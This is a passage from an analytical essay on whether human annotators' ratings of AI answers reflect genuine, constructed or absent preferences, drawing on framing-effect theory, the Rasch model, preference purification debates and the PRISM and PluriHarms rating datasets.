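| Step | "Saved" | "Die" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first programme certainly saves some people. | The first programme certainly condemns some people to death. |
| 2 | The second might save nobody. | The second might let nobody die. |
| 3 | It isn't worth risking that nobody is saved. | It is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. |
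| 4 | So the first programme is better. | So the second programme is better. |

The person accepts every claim in the first three rows when considering it alone, and nothing in the descriptions is false. But the left column leads to one conclusion and the right column to its opposite. Gold and List call dispositions like these *implicitly inconsistent*. They prove that a person who decides in this way can reach opposite conclusions by different paths if and only if their initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the question. Implicit inconsistency is therefore the *logical condition* for a framing effect. The *empirical condition* is that the two presentations actually lead the person down two such paths. Someone could satisfy the first condition and never show a framing effect, because no wording started them on the second path.

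Gold and List apply the same model to bets, with one path starting from the odds and the other from the prize. They cite a 1989 study by Schkade and Johnson that recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. People who reversed their preferences spent more of their time looking at payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. This is useful because it is evidence about the path that doesn't depend on the choice the path is supposed to explain. Gold and List acknowledge that we need more research on when the empirical condition holds.

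The annotator might believe that feedback should tell writers what to change, and also that nobody should discourage a beginner. Each principle seems reasonable alone, but if neither allows exceptions, they lead to opposite rankings of the two answers.

On this model, the annotator's responses could be perfectly repeatable and still result from faulty reasoning. The annotator may or may not have had a preference beforehand. In Gold and List's main example, the person has no initial disposition to rank either programme above the other. But Gold and List point out that the effect can also occur in someone who initially ranks the first programme higher, because the principle about certain death would overrule that ranking when the principle came first.

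### Whether every pattern fits

A context includes the date, the weather and whatever the annotator read last. If a preference may depend on any of these, no two marks come from the same context, and a different mark is never evidence that the annotator lacks a preference. Even an annotator who tossed a coin before each mark would count as having a preference, one that is extremely dependent on context. Ten comparisons of the same two answers can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of marks, and each sequence is fitted exactly by some function from the ten contexts to the choices.

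Appealing to salient properties doesn't remove the problem. If we explain each candid mark by saying that faults were salient, and each flattering mark by saying that encouragement was salient, then two properties and one weighing relation fit all 1,024 sequences.

Dietrich and List reply that their model makes definite predictions once we add hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which contexts produce them and how the person weighs the properties. One such hypothesis can be enough. If at most three properties can be salient at once, options can differ in at most 2³ = 8 combinations of salient properties, so a person who strictly ranked nine options in a single state would refute the hypothesis. If every context produces the same state, the person's preferences cannot vary with context. When a prediction fails, a researcher can blame the added hypothesis instead of the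 model, but Dietrich and List point out that this happens throughout science.

This shows that the model can be made testable, but not that any particular explanation of an annotator's marks has been tested. If a developer sees a flattering mark and only then decides that encouragement was salient, the mark doesn't test that explanation. The developer would need to predict what the wording would make salient, or measure salience separately, as Schkade and Johnson did by recording what people looked at.

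Another reply is to limit which differences between contexts may count. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would choose Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse. His preferences seem circular unless staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Broome's test treats these outcomes as different if avoiding cowardice is a reason to prefer one to the other. By the same test, a writer's inexperience could be a relevant difference for the annotator, but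 the time of day could not.

Dietrich and List report that Broome also used this kind of problem against followers of David Hume who think rationality requires consistency but places no limits on what people may care about. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, consistency rules out almost nothing. Broome concluded that this moderate Humean view collapses into an extreme one, on which rationality requires hardly anything.

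Broome's test works for judging whether preferences are rational, but it is too strict for judging whether someone has a preference. An annotator might reliably favour answers with British spelling in the morning and American spelling in the afternoon. The time of day is no reason to switch, but the annotator could still have a real, if strange, preference that depends on context. We could instead count every difference that matters *to the annotator*. But this is close to the rule Thoma uses to describe options, and Beck's objection to her would apply here too, because we can't decide what matters to the annotator without already knowing something about their preferences.

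The more promising restriction is to require that the mapping predict choices that were not used to construct it. Dietrich and List claim the ability to make such predictions as a strength of the reason-based approach. The same properties can recur in new combinations, so someone who knows how a person weighs them can predict that person's choices in unobserved contexts.

Suppose an annotator compares 20 pairs of answers under one wording, and we know every answer's accuracy and warmth scores. We could estimate the weight on accuracy from the first ten choices and use it to predict the other ten. If the annotator were tossing coins, we would have an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of predicting at least nine of the ten correctly. The estimate would also fail if no single weight fitted the choices. For example, the annotator might choose the candid answer about the story, which requires a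 weight above 4/7, and then choose an answer scoring 5 for accuracy and 8 for warmth over one scoring 8 and 5, which requires a weight below 1/2. A developer could keep the model by supposing that the weight had changed between the two comparisons, but each such adjustment fits the model to choices it was meant to predict.

Predictable choices reflect a preference only if they also depend on how the annotator compares the options. A habit of clicking on the left, for example, makes choices easy to predict but isn't a preference between the options.

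### Can it be rational to prefer differently under different frames?

Gold and List attribute every framing effect to some failure of rationality. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, arguing in *Frame It Again* (2020) that a person can rationally prefer one option under one description and a different option under another, even while knowing that both descriptions apply to the same thing.

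Bermúdez's central example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people. He would also rather fail them than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences like these quasi-cyclical. If Agamemnon had to rank the act the same way under both descriptions, his preferences would form a cycle, with the act ranked both above and below failing his ships and his people.

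Bermúdez defends only some framing effects. The two descriptions of the sacrifice bring out different and important things, and Agamemnon would understand his situation less well if he considered only one of them. This seems right, and it distinguishes his case from the label on a pack of beef, where a shopper who switches between "lean" and "fat" doesn't understand the meat any better.

It is harder to accept that both preferences could remain rational once Agamemnon has thought the matter through. On Gold and List's model, he accepts principles that imply opposite verdicts on the same act, so he must give up at least one of them. Bermúdez could reply that Agamemnon has competing reasons rather than exceptionless principles. The act would honour Artemis, which counts in its favour, but it would also kill his daughter, which counts against it. People often accept competing reasons like these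 without contradicting themselves.

But if preferences take in everything that matters to a choice, as Hausman's do, and Agamemnon has only competing reasons, neither description has given him a preference between the sacrifice and failing the fleet. If each description does give him a preference, it does so by leaving out something he knows and cares about, and he can hardly offer that omission as a justification. Perhaps he can't bring the two considerations together because each makes sense to him only from its own point of view. That might excuse him for having no settled preference, but it wouldn't justify having two conflicting ones.

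An annotator can have a context-relative preference without being rational in this way, since people can be reliably unreasonable. The dispute matters more if the annotator reads both of the developer's questions together, agrees that they ask for the same judgment, and still gives different answers. Gold and List mention research in which some people kept their choices after the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, which they take to suggest that some people are willing to hold inconsistent beliefs. Bermúdez's view allows a more charitable interpretation when each question brings out something the other leaves out. That interpretation would be hard to apply to the two students who refused to change their prices for the bets, because they could see the same odds and prizes each time.

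## Telling a hidden preference from an absent one

Someone who insists that the annotator prefers the candid answer can attribute every mark for the flattering answer to a mask, such as haste, politeness or fatigue. Someone who insists that the annotator has no preference can attribute every mark for the candid answer to a mimic, such as a hint in the question. Collecting more marks won't settle the disagreement unless something limits the interferences that each side may assume.

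### Behaviour fits too many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The *reward function*, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains everything about how well or badly the person pursues what they value. The person's *policy*, π, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

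Every reward function fits an agent's policy π under some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. More observation can't narrow down the reward function, since the theorem holds even if the observer already knows π completely.

At least five pairs fit the annotator's two marks, candid under the first wording and flattering under the second:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
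|---|---|
| candour | picks the more valued answer, unless the second wording interferes |
| flattery | picks the more valued answer, unless the first wording interferes |
| candour under the first wording, flattery under the second | always picks the more valued answer |
| flattery under the first wording, candour under the second | always picks the less valued answer |
| neither | follows the wording |

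Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't help, where a pair's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If we reverse the sign of a reward function and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. So a description of an annotator who values candour and pursues it sensibly is about as simple as a description of one who values flattery and reliably acts against that preference.

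Some of the simplest pairs are also ones that nobody would accept. Any program for a pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the person's policy π, and it needs only a little more to define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Under that reward function, no action is ever a mistake. A pair that matches our ordinary judgments would also have to record the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that such details make the sensible pair more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their formal results also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

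An observer who wants an answer therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what goals people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational, and behaviour alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

If people's mistakes are systematic, the common assumption that they are noisily rational is too strong. Under this assumption, people make mistakes but are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, so an annotator who always chose flattering answers out of politeness would count as valuing flattery.

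A weaker assumption would be enough to interpret the annotator who picks the candid answer in 9 of 10 unhurried comparisons and 3 of 10 hurried ones. If we assume that people who have time to read both answers usually pick the one they prefer, then this annotator prefers candour, and haste interferes with their choices. We can't establish this assumption from the marks, but few people would dispute it, and it doesn't require us to judge which answer is better.

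Evidence about how someone decides can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the better one takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident betting that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but we could tell which goal she had if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's betting.

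This is evidence about what Guala calls the causal basis, which his schema leaves in brackets. It is difficult to use because we would have to know which states of Alice's brain stand for the cards and which for Bob's manner. In practice we would watch what she did when she already knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work with a human Alice, but only because we already bring so many normative assumptions to the task.

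### One disposition, opposite acts

The sociologist Richard LaPiere published the classic case of apparent inconsistency in 1934. He had travelled widely in the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Asian people. Of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited, only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to each place, asking whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

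Many readers of LaPiere concluded that attitudes have little to do with behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) call this a misinterpretation in *Attitudes versus actions*. In their account, LaPiere saw a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he found a discrepancy between this tendency and what a questionnaire measures.

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a way that one disposition could produce such acts. Some acts are harder than others, and a person with a stronger attitude will overcome greater difficulties to act on it. Refusing guests in a letter is easier than turning them away at the desk, which means facing them and perhaps causing a scene. A moderately hostile owner could therefore refuse guests by letter but accept them in person without being inconsistent. It would be puzzling if an owner turned the couple away in person and then wrote to say they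 were welcome.

Campbell wanted to measure attitudes with a strict version of this idea, on which anyone who performs a difficult act also performs every easier one. As Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain, real answers are too irregular for that. Researchers now use the Rasch model, which replaces the strict rule with a probability:

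P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here P is the probability that the person performs the act, θ is the strength of their disposition, and δ is the difficulty of the act in that situation.

| Strength of disposition | Easy act (δ = 0) | Hard act (δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| θ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| θ = 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Someone with θ = 1 will probably perform the easy act and probably not the hard one, although their disposition is the same both times. The model also predicts that ranking people by how likely they are to act gives the same order in every situation. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ, so two people's log odds differ by the difference between their θs, whatever δ is.

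The model can fit LaPiere's figures, but only with a large difference in difficulty between the two acts. The odds of a refusal were 118 to 10 by letter and 1 to 250 in person. If every owner had the same θ, the difference would have to be ln(11.8 × 250), or about 8. An owner with an even chance of refusing by letter would then refuse in person about once in 3,000 visits. The difference may be that large, but the model would fit any other pair of percentages just as well with a different δ. It does predict that the owners most likely to refuse by letter were also the most likely to refuse in person, but a single refusal in person is too few to test this.

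The letter and the visit may also have differed in ways other than difficulty. An owner reading the letter had to imagine members of a group, while an owner at the desk met two particular people travelling with LaPiere. Only about half the places replied, and the person who replied may not have been the one who had met the couple. According to *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010), the study is impossible to replicate today, so nobody can settle these doubts by running it again.

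### Tests of the threshold model

Kaiser and Wilson tried the Rasch model on a survey from the 1984 American presidential election, in which 2,257 people answered 44 questions about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. A single scale from favouring Mondale to favouring Reagan fitted every question acceptably, but a model with separate attitudes to the two candidates fitted significantly better. The correlation between these attitudes was only −0.44. Some people apparently voted for Reagan because they liked him, and others because they disliked Mondale.

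The single scale predicted votes almost as well as the two attitudes did. Among people who later reported their vote, always guessing Reagan would have been right for 58%, the single scale was right for 87%, and the two attitudes were right for 88%. So one number can predict choices well and still misdescribe the attitudes behind them. The annotator's marks could likewise come from separate attitudes to candour and encouragement that a single "preference for candour" would hide.

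This was a weak test of Campbell's idea in particular. His approach normally requires researchers to rank acts by difficulty in advance, and Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that they had no such ranking for the election questions.

Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, came closer to comparing what people say with what they do. They used questionnaires from 787 residents of Saxony-Anhalt, Germany. Fifty items covered what people had done to protect the environment, and 48 covered how they evaluated such behaviour, what others expected of them, whether they felt able to do it, and whether they intended to. If one disposition produces both kinds of answer, the two sets of items should rank people similarly. The two scores correlated at 0.65, or 0.83 after correcting for measurement error. When the researchers split the items into halves that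 each contained both kinds, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.94.

These high correlations support the idea that what people report doing and what they say they value have a lot in common. But a corrected correlation of 0.83 means that the two scores share about 69% of their reliable variation (0.83²), compared with 88% for the mixed halves, so each kind of item seems to measure something the other doesn't. Even the "deeds" were self-reported, so the study doesn't cover the gap LaPiere found, although Kaiser and colleagues cite other research in which their measure predicted energy consumption.

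They also tried to show that comparisons between people don't depend on the questionnaire. For five people, they divided the difference in score between one pair by the difference between another pair. The 45 ratios changed by only 2.1% on average from one mixed half to the other. This adds little to the correlations, because they had picked five people whose two scores fell on the line relating the halves, and such ratios can't change for points exactly on a straight line.

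An old objection, which worried Campbell himself, is that explaining acts by an attitude inferred from them is circular, like Molière's doctor explaining that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this circularity by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and predicting a different set, as they did with the election questions and the later votes.

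The assumption that an act is equally difficult for everybody is harder to defend. Kaiser and Wilson say that people in the same society generally face the same difficulties, but that researchers must check this each time. Suppose one annotator has θ = 2 and a sympathy for beginners that raises the difficulty of picking the candid answer under the second wording to 4. Another has θ = 1, no such sympathy, and a difficulty of 1. Under the second wording, the first annotator picks the candid answer 12% of the time and the other picks it 50% of the time, although the first would pick it more often under a wording that was equally easy for both.

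The model also can't show whether one person has a preference at all, because only the difference θ − δ affects the choices, which makes the zero point arbitrary. An annotator might pick the candid answer 73% of the time under the first wording and 12% under the second. If the first wording is neutral, then θ = 1, and the second wording makes a preference for candour harder to express. If the second wording is neutral, then θ = −2, and the first wording pushes someone who prefers flattery towards candour. Kaiser and colleagues accept that psychologists can't expect to find an absolute zero like the one physicists found for temperature. Their measures can show that one annotator favours candour more than another does, but not which answer either of them prefers.

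### Removing the interference, weakening it and waiting

Suppose the developer and a critic agree on what a neutral question looks like. They suspect that the second wording pushes the annotator towards flattery, and they can vary the strength of the push, *m*, for example by saying more or less about how nervous the writer is. If the push works like a difficulty in the Rasch model, the probability of a candid mark is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m))). The table compares a masked preference for candour (θ = 1) with no preference (θ = 0). The last column shows an invented context-relative preference, with the annotator favouring flattery 90% of the time when the question mentions a nervous writer and candour 90% of the time otherwise.

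| Push towards flattery | Masked preference | No preference | Context-relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong (m = 3) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| weak (m = 1) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| none (m = 0) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| strong, towards candour (m = −3) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A masked preference looks much like no preference under a strong push in either direction, so the two are easiest to distinguish when the push is absent. An annotator with a masked preference then picks the candid answer most of the time, while one with no preference splits evenly or follows some other cue, such as which answer comes first. The developer should therefore remove the push in several ways, perhaps by not mentioning that the writer is nervous, by describing a confident writer, and by saying nothing about the writer. The marks should agree across these versions if the annotator had a preference all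 along, but may not if each version helps to construct the preference.

Changes in strength are a less reliable guide. In the table, the context-relative annotator switches abruptly when the question mentions nerves. But if the annotator's weight on accuracy fell gradually from 0.7 to 0.4 as the description became more touching, the marks would also change gradually, and the preference would still depend on context.

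One test, based on Campbell's model, is to compare several annotators. Those who most often favour candour about poems and business plans, where nothing pushes them either way, should resist the push longest when they judge the short story. If annotators have no preference about candour, their marks on the poems and plans shouldn't predict who resists. The test doesn't need a zero point, but the push must be about equally strong for everyone.

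The developer could also wait, since the effect of an interference such as a touching letter from the writer may wear off in a week. A masked preference for candour should then reappear without anyone giving a new reason for it. But an annotator whose preference depends on context would also return to the candid answer once the letter's effect wore off, and would switch back on rereading it. Removing and restoring an interference can therefore give evidence that the annotator has a preference, but it can't show whether that preference is masked or context-relative. To tell these apart, the developer has to know how the letter influenced the annotator.

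### How long constructed preferences last

Waiting works as a test only if preferences that people construct for one decision don't persist. Simon and colleagues studied this with job offers like those in their earlier experiments, where students' ratings of a job's features shifted to favour the job they were choosing.

In the first experiment, 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated job features from −5 to +5, then chose between a better-paid job and one with a private office and a shorter commute. They rated the features again immediately after choosing and a week later, after learning that both companies had moved to another state. In the second experiment, 82 students made the same choice and then a second one, between jobs that differed in location, promotion prospects, training and whether old friends worked there. They gave their last ratings after a delay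 of 10 to 15 minutes.

The table shows how strongly the average ratings favoured the job each student chose.

| Choice | Before | Just after choosing | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (one week) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 2, first choice (under 15 minutes) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Experiment 2, second choice (10 minutes) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

The shift had disappeared after a week, and for the second pair of jobs it had mostly disappeared within ten minutes. The exception was the first choice in the second experiment, where students who chose the better-paid job still favoured it much more after the delay than at the start (1.19 against 0.31). The researchers had no clear explanation. They note that the same choice had no such effect after a week in the first experiment, though those were different students.

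The groups were small, so the ratings may not have fully returned to their starting point, even though the remaining difference wasn't significant. Students in the first experiment also rated each feature's importance from 0 to 8. The importance of features that counted against their choice fell from 5.7 to 4.57 and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. All the jobs were imaginary. Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting effects when the features are new to people, as when first-time parents compare pushchairs, or when people keep going back over a decision.

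The students' first ratings already leaned towards the jobs they went on to choose, and Simon and colleagues describe the shifts that later faded as amplifying existing preferences, not reversing them. This fits the idea that people bring evaluations to a decision and construct a clearer preference from them for the occasion. Nobody asked the students to choose between the same two jobs again, so the experiments don't show whether they would have chosen differently after the shifts faded.

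### Does a hidden preference need an inner rational agent?

Economists who advise on public policy have the same problem as the developer. If customers in a cafeteria pick whatever is at the front of the counter, the manager can't use their choices to decide what to put there. Many behavioural economists would ask what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Critics, following Hausman, call this approach *preference purification*.

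In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell's psychology explains the person's mistakes, but the agent inside has no psychology, and nobody has described the reasoning by which it reaches its preferences.

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, develops the point with an experiment on snacks. People chose a snack for delivery a week later, and the hungrier they were when choosing, the more likely they were to pick something filling and unhealthy. Their present hunger looks like an interference because it has no obvious bearing on what they will want next week. But Sugden thinks that hunger works by directing attention, which is part of how people weigh the good and bad points of any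 option. Taking away the influences on attention therefore doesn't uncover a decision made without them. We would have to say how much attention each feature ought to get, and he doubts that there is a neutral answer. Even giving every feature equal attention won't do, because the result depends on how we count features, and health and slimness might be one feature or two.

The annotator's scores from the previous section illustrate this. If accuracy and warmth get equal weight, the candid answer averages 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so the annotator prefers flattery. But suppose we split accuracy into finding faults and avoiding false praise, give each answer its old accuracy score on both, and weight the three features equally. Accuracy then gets two thirds of the weight, so the candid answer averages 7.3 and the flattering one 6.7, and the "neutral" preference switches to candour.

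Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms, including the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He also distinguishes his own view of welfare economics from those of the behavioural economists being criticised. He suggests finding people's preferences by presenting the options without bias. He also suggests that we can infer preferences from other facts about a person. Joe picks cake in the cafeteria, but he generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these facts that Joe prefers fruit, without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

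Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that offering someone a choice between two bets isn't obviously biased, and neither is asking what each is worth, yet the two methods yield different preferences. Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been short of money in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. To say that his regret at the mirror shows what he really prefers, we would need to know what correct reasoning is, and why he reasons correctly at the mirror but not at the counter.

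This seems a good answer to the argument from regret. It is also unclear how the example fits Hausman's own view of preferences as total rankings, since Joe's ranking at the counter would then put the cake first.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, gives a different reply to the objection, which is that a theory can require preferences to be well informed and consistent without specifying how they formed, so it needs no inner agent. He illustrates this with a criterion proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices vary with the frame, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about what the options are. Beck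 (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, also proposes distinguishing procedural from structural rationality, roughly how people arrive at their preferences and whether those preferences fit together.

Fumagalli's reply successfully defends talking about informed preferences, but it gives up much of what someone looking for a hidden preference wanted. The annotator has picked each answer over the other, so unless one mark rests on a mistake, the criterion gives no ranking. Fumagalli suggests that when frames change how much people would pay for something, economists can work out a range. A range wouldn't help with the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, who consistently priced the big-prize bet higher but consistently chose the safer one.

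The exception for demonstrable mistakes is more useful, because it lets us test some claims about masks without appealing to ideal reasoning. Haste can mask a preference by keeping the annotator from noticing what the answers contain. Hunger in the snack experiment, and perhaps sympathy for a nervous beginner, change how much people care about things they have noticed, and Sugden's objection applies fully to these cases.

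Fumagalli mentions two kinds of evidence that could help tell these cases apart: eye-tracking and factual questions with checkable answers. If an annotator hurriedly chooses the flattering answer, the developer could ask whether either answer mentioned a problem with the story's ending. An annotator who doesn't know probably missed the criticism, and if they change their mark after rereading the answers, the developer can reasonably treat the first mark as a mistake. If the annotator remembers the criticism and still prefers the flattering answer, they didn't miss it through haste, and the developer would need some other reason to discount the mark.

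## What repeated human ratings of AI answers show

The simplest way to check an annotator's rating is to ask for it again. Few developers do, so most datasets don't show whether people would give the same rating twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that come closer to allowing this check. In PRISM, people score language models' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people read requests that someone might send an AI system and score each from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from these scores that many annotations don't express a genuine preference.

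### How often the scores changed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for scores that ought to agree by pairing requests with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with a program that turns each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The minimum similarity for a pair was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

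By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate in PluriHarms was 36.7%, close to the overall rate. In PRISM it was 56.4%, almost three times the overall rate.

The two PRISM figures probably come from different sets of pairs, although a median can also exceed an overall rate if a few people contribute many pairs and are unusually consistent. An appendix applies the same 0.9 threshold to a much larger set, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. The average gap between scores, 23.7 points, also fits the larger set better. If 80% of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to bring the overall average to 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely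 differed by an average of 35 points.

The larger set isn't necessarily better evidence. Because the program compared requests, it could pair two different answers to the same request. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. Someone who rates a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same request 30 hasn't changed their mind. If the researchers matched the larger set in the same way, we can't learn much from its high rate about whether people change their minds.

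PluriHarms has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records its students' grades, and the second asks what personal details it records. Annotators scored the second request 23 points higher on average, as the researchers expected. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons are differences in the expected direction.

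### Forty-four repeated ratings

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which one person twice scored the same model's identical answer to the same request, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into four categories. They call a score a "measurement artifact" when it reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or careless reading.

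| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

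The sample is small, and three of the pairs could come from the three scores for the greeting alone. The researchers also picked only pairs that disagreed, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are among people who answer consistently.

The researchers classified each pair without asking the annotators what they had been thinking. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the pairs about subjective or value-laden matters. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the result largely follows from how they assigned the categories.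 They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

The results also give limited support to the researchers' claim that these failures are common in judgments about values. Only four of the 44 pairs had value-laden content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The non-attitudes were all about routine exchanges or factual questions. For example, one person scored an accurate explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15.

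### The same request in different words

The relevant evidence on framing effects is the three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the requests | Average harm scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
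| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but someone could read the first as sabotage and the second as a reckless attempt to generate more electricity. If so, the wordings aren't information-equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense. A single researcher decided what the differences between the requests meant, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen the results.

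The two app requests had almost the same average score, even though more than a fifth of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences must have roughly cancelled out, so the wording didn't push everyone in the same direction. Some of these annotators might have changed their scores just as much if they had read the same wording twice, but we can't tell how many because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice.

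Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded requests. Rewording had a statistically significant effect for one pair but not the other.

### What the filter removes

Their most striking practical result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator with at least five scores in a theme, they calculated

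inconsistency = variance of the scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in random groups of the annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across requests chosen at random. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those with ratios above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive and make the combined judgments more permissive too.

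But this ratio compares each annotator's scores for different requests, so it doesn't measure whether annotators change their minds. An annotator who gives every privacy request 80 has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. Another who gives scores from 10 to 90, depending on how sensitive the information is, could have a ratio above 1 and still give the same scores a month later. Filtering by this ratio might remove careless annotators, but it might also remove the ones who pay most attention to detail.

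The size of the effect is also unclear. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict on each request. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 requests, or both counts combined, 28 of about 150. In the second case, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

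### Does a genuine preference have to be consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a genuine preference. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent, but may not be judging what the developer meant. In their formal framework, an annotator's attitude to an item is favourable, unfavourable or absent. The wording, timing and order of presentation can affect the response but aren't part of the attitude. An annotator who has a preference should almost always give the same response to two versions of the same question.

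A defender of context-relative preferences rejects that assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues are more flexible elsewhere. They say constructed preferences carry some information about what people value, and that a developer can reasonably treat a choice made in 75% of contexts as a weak preference.

Their role-model example fits two stable dispositions with different triggers. The annotator may always approve of balanced answers and always dislike evasive ones. If the neutral reply seemed balanced at first and evasive later, the annotator would score it high and then lower without any change in what they value. The researchers explain the scores in much the same way, but call the result a constructed preference.

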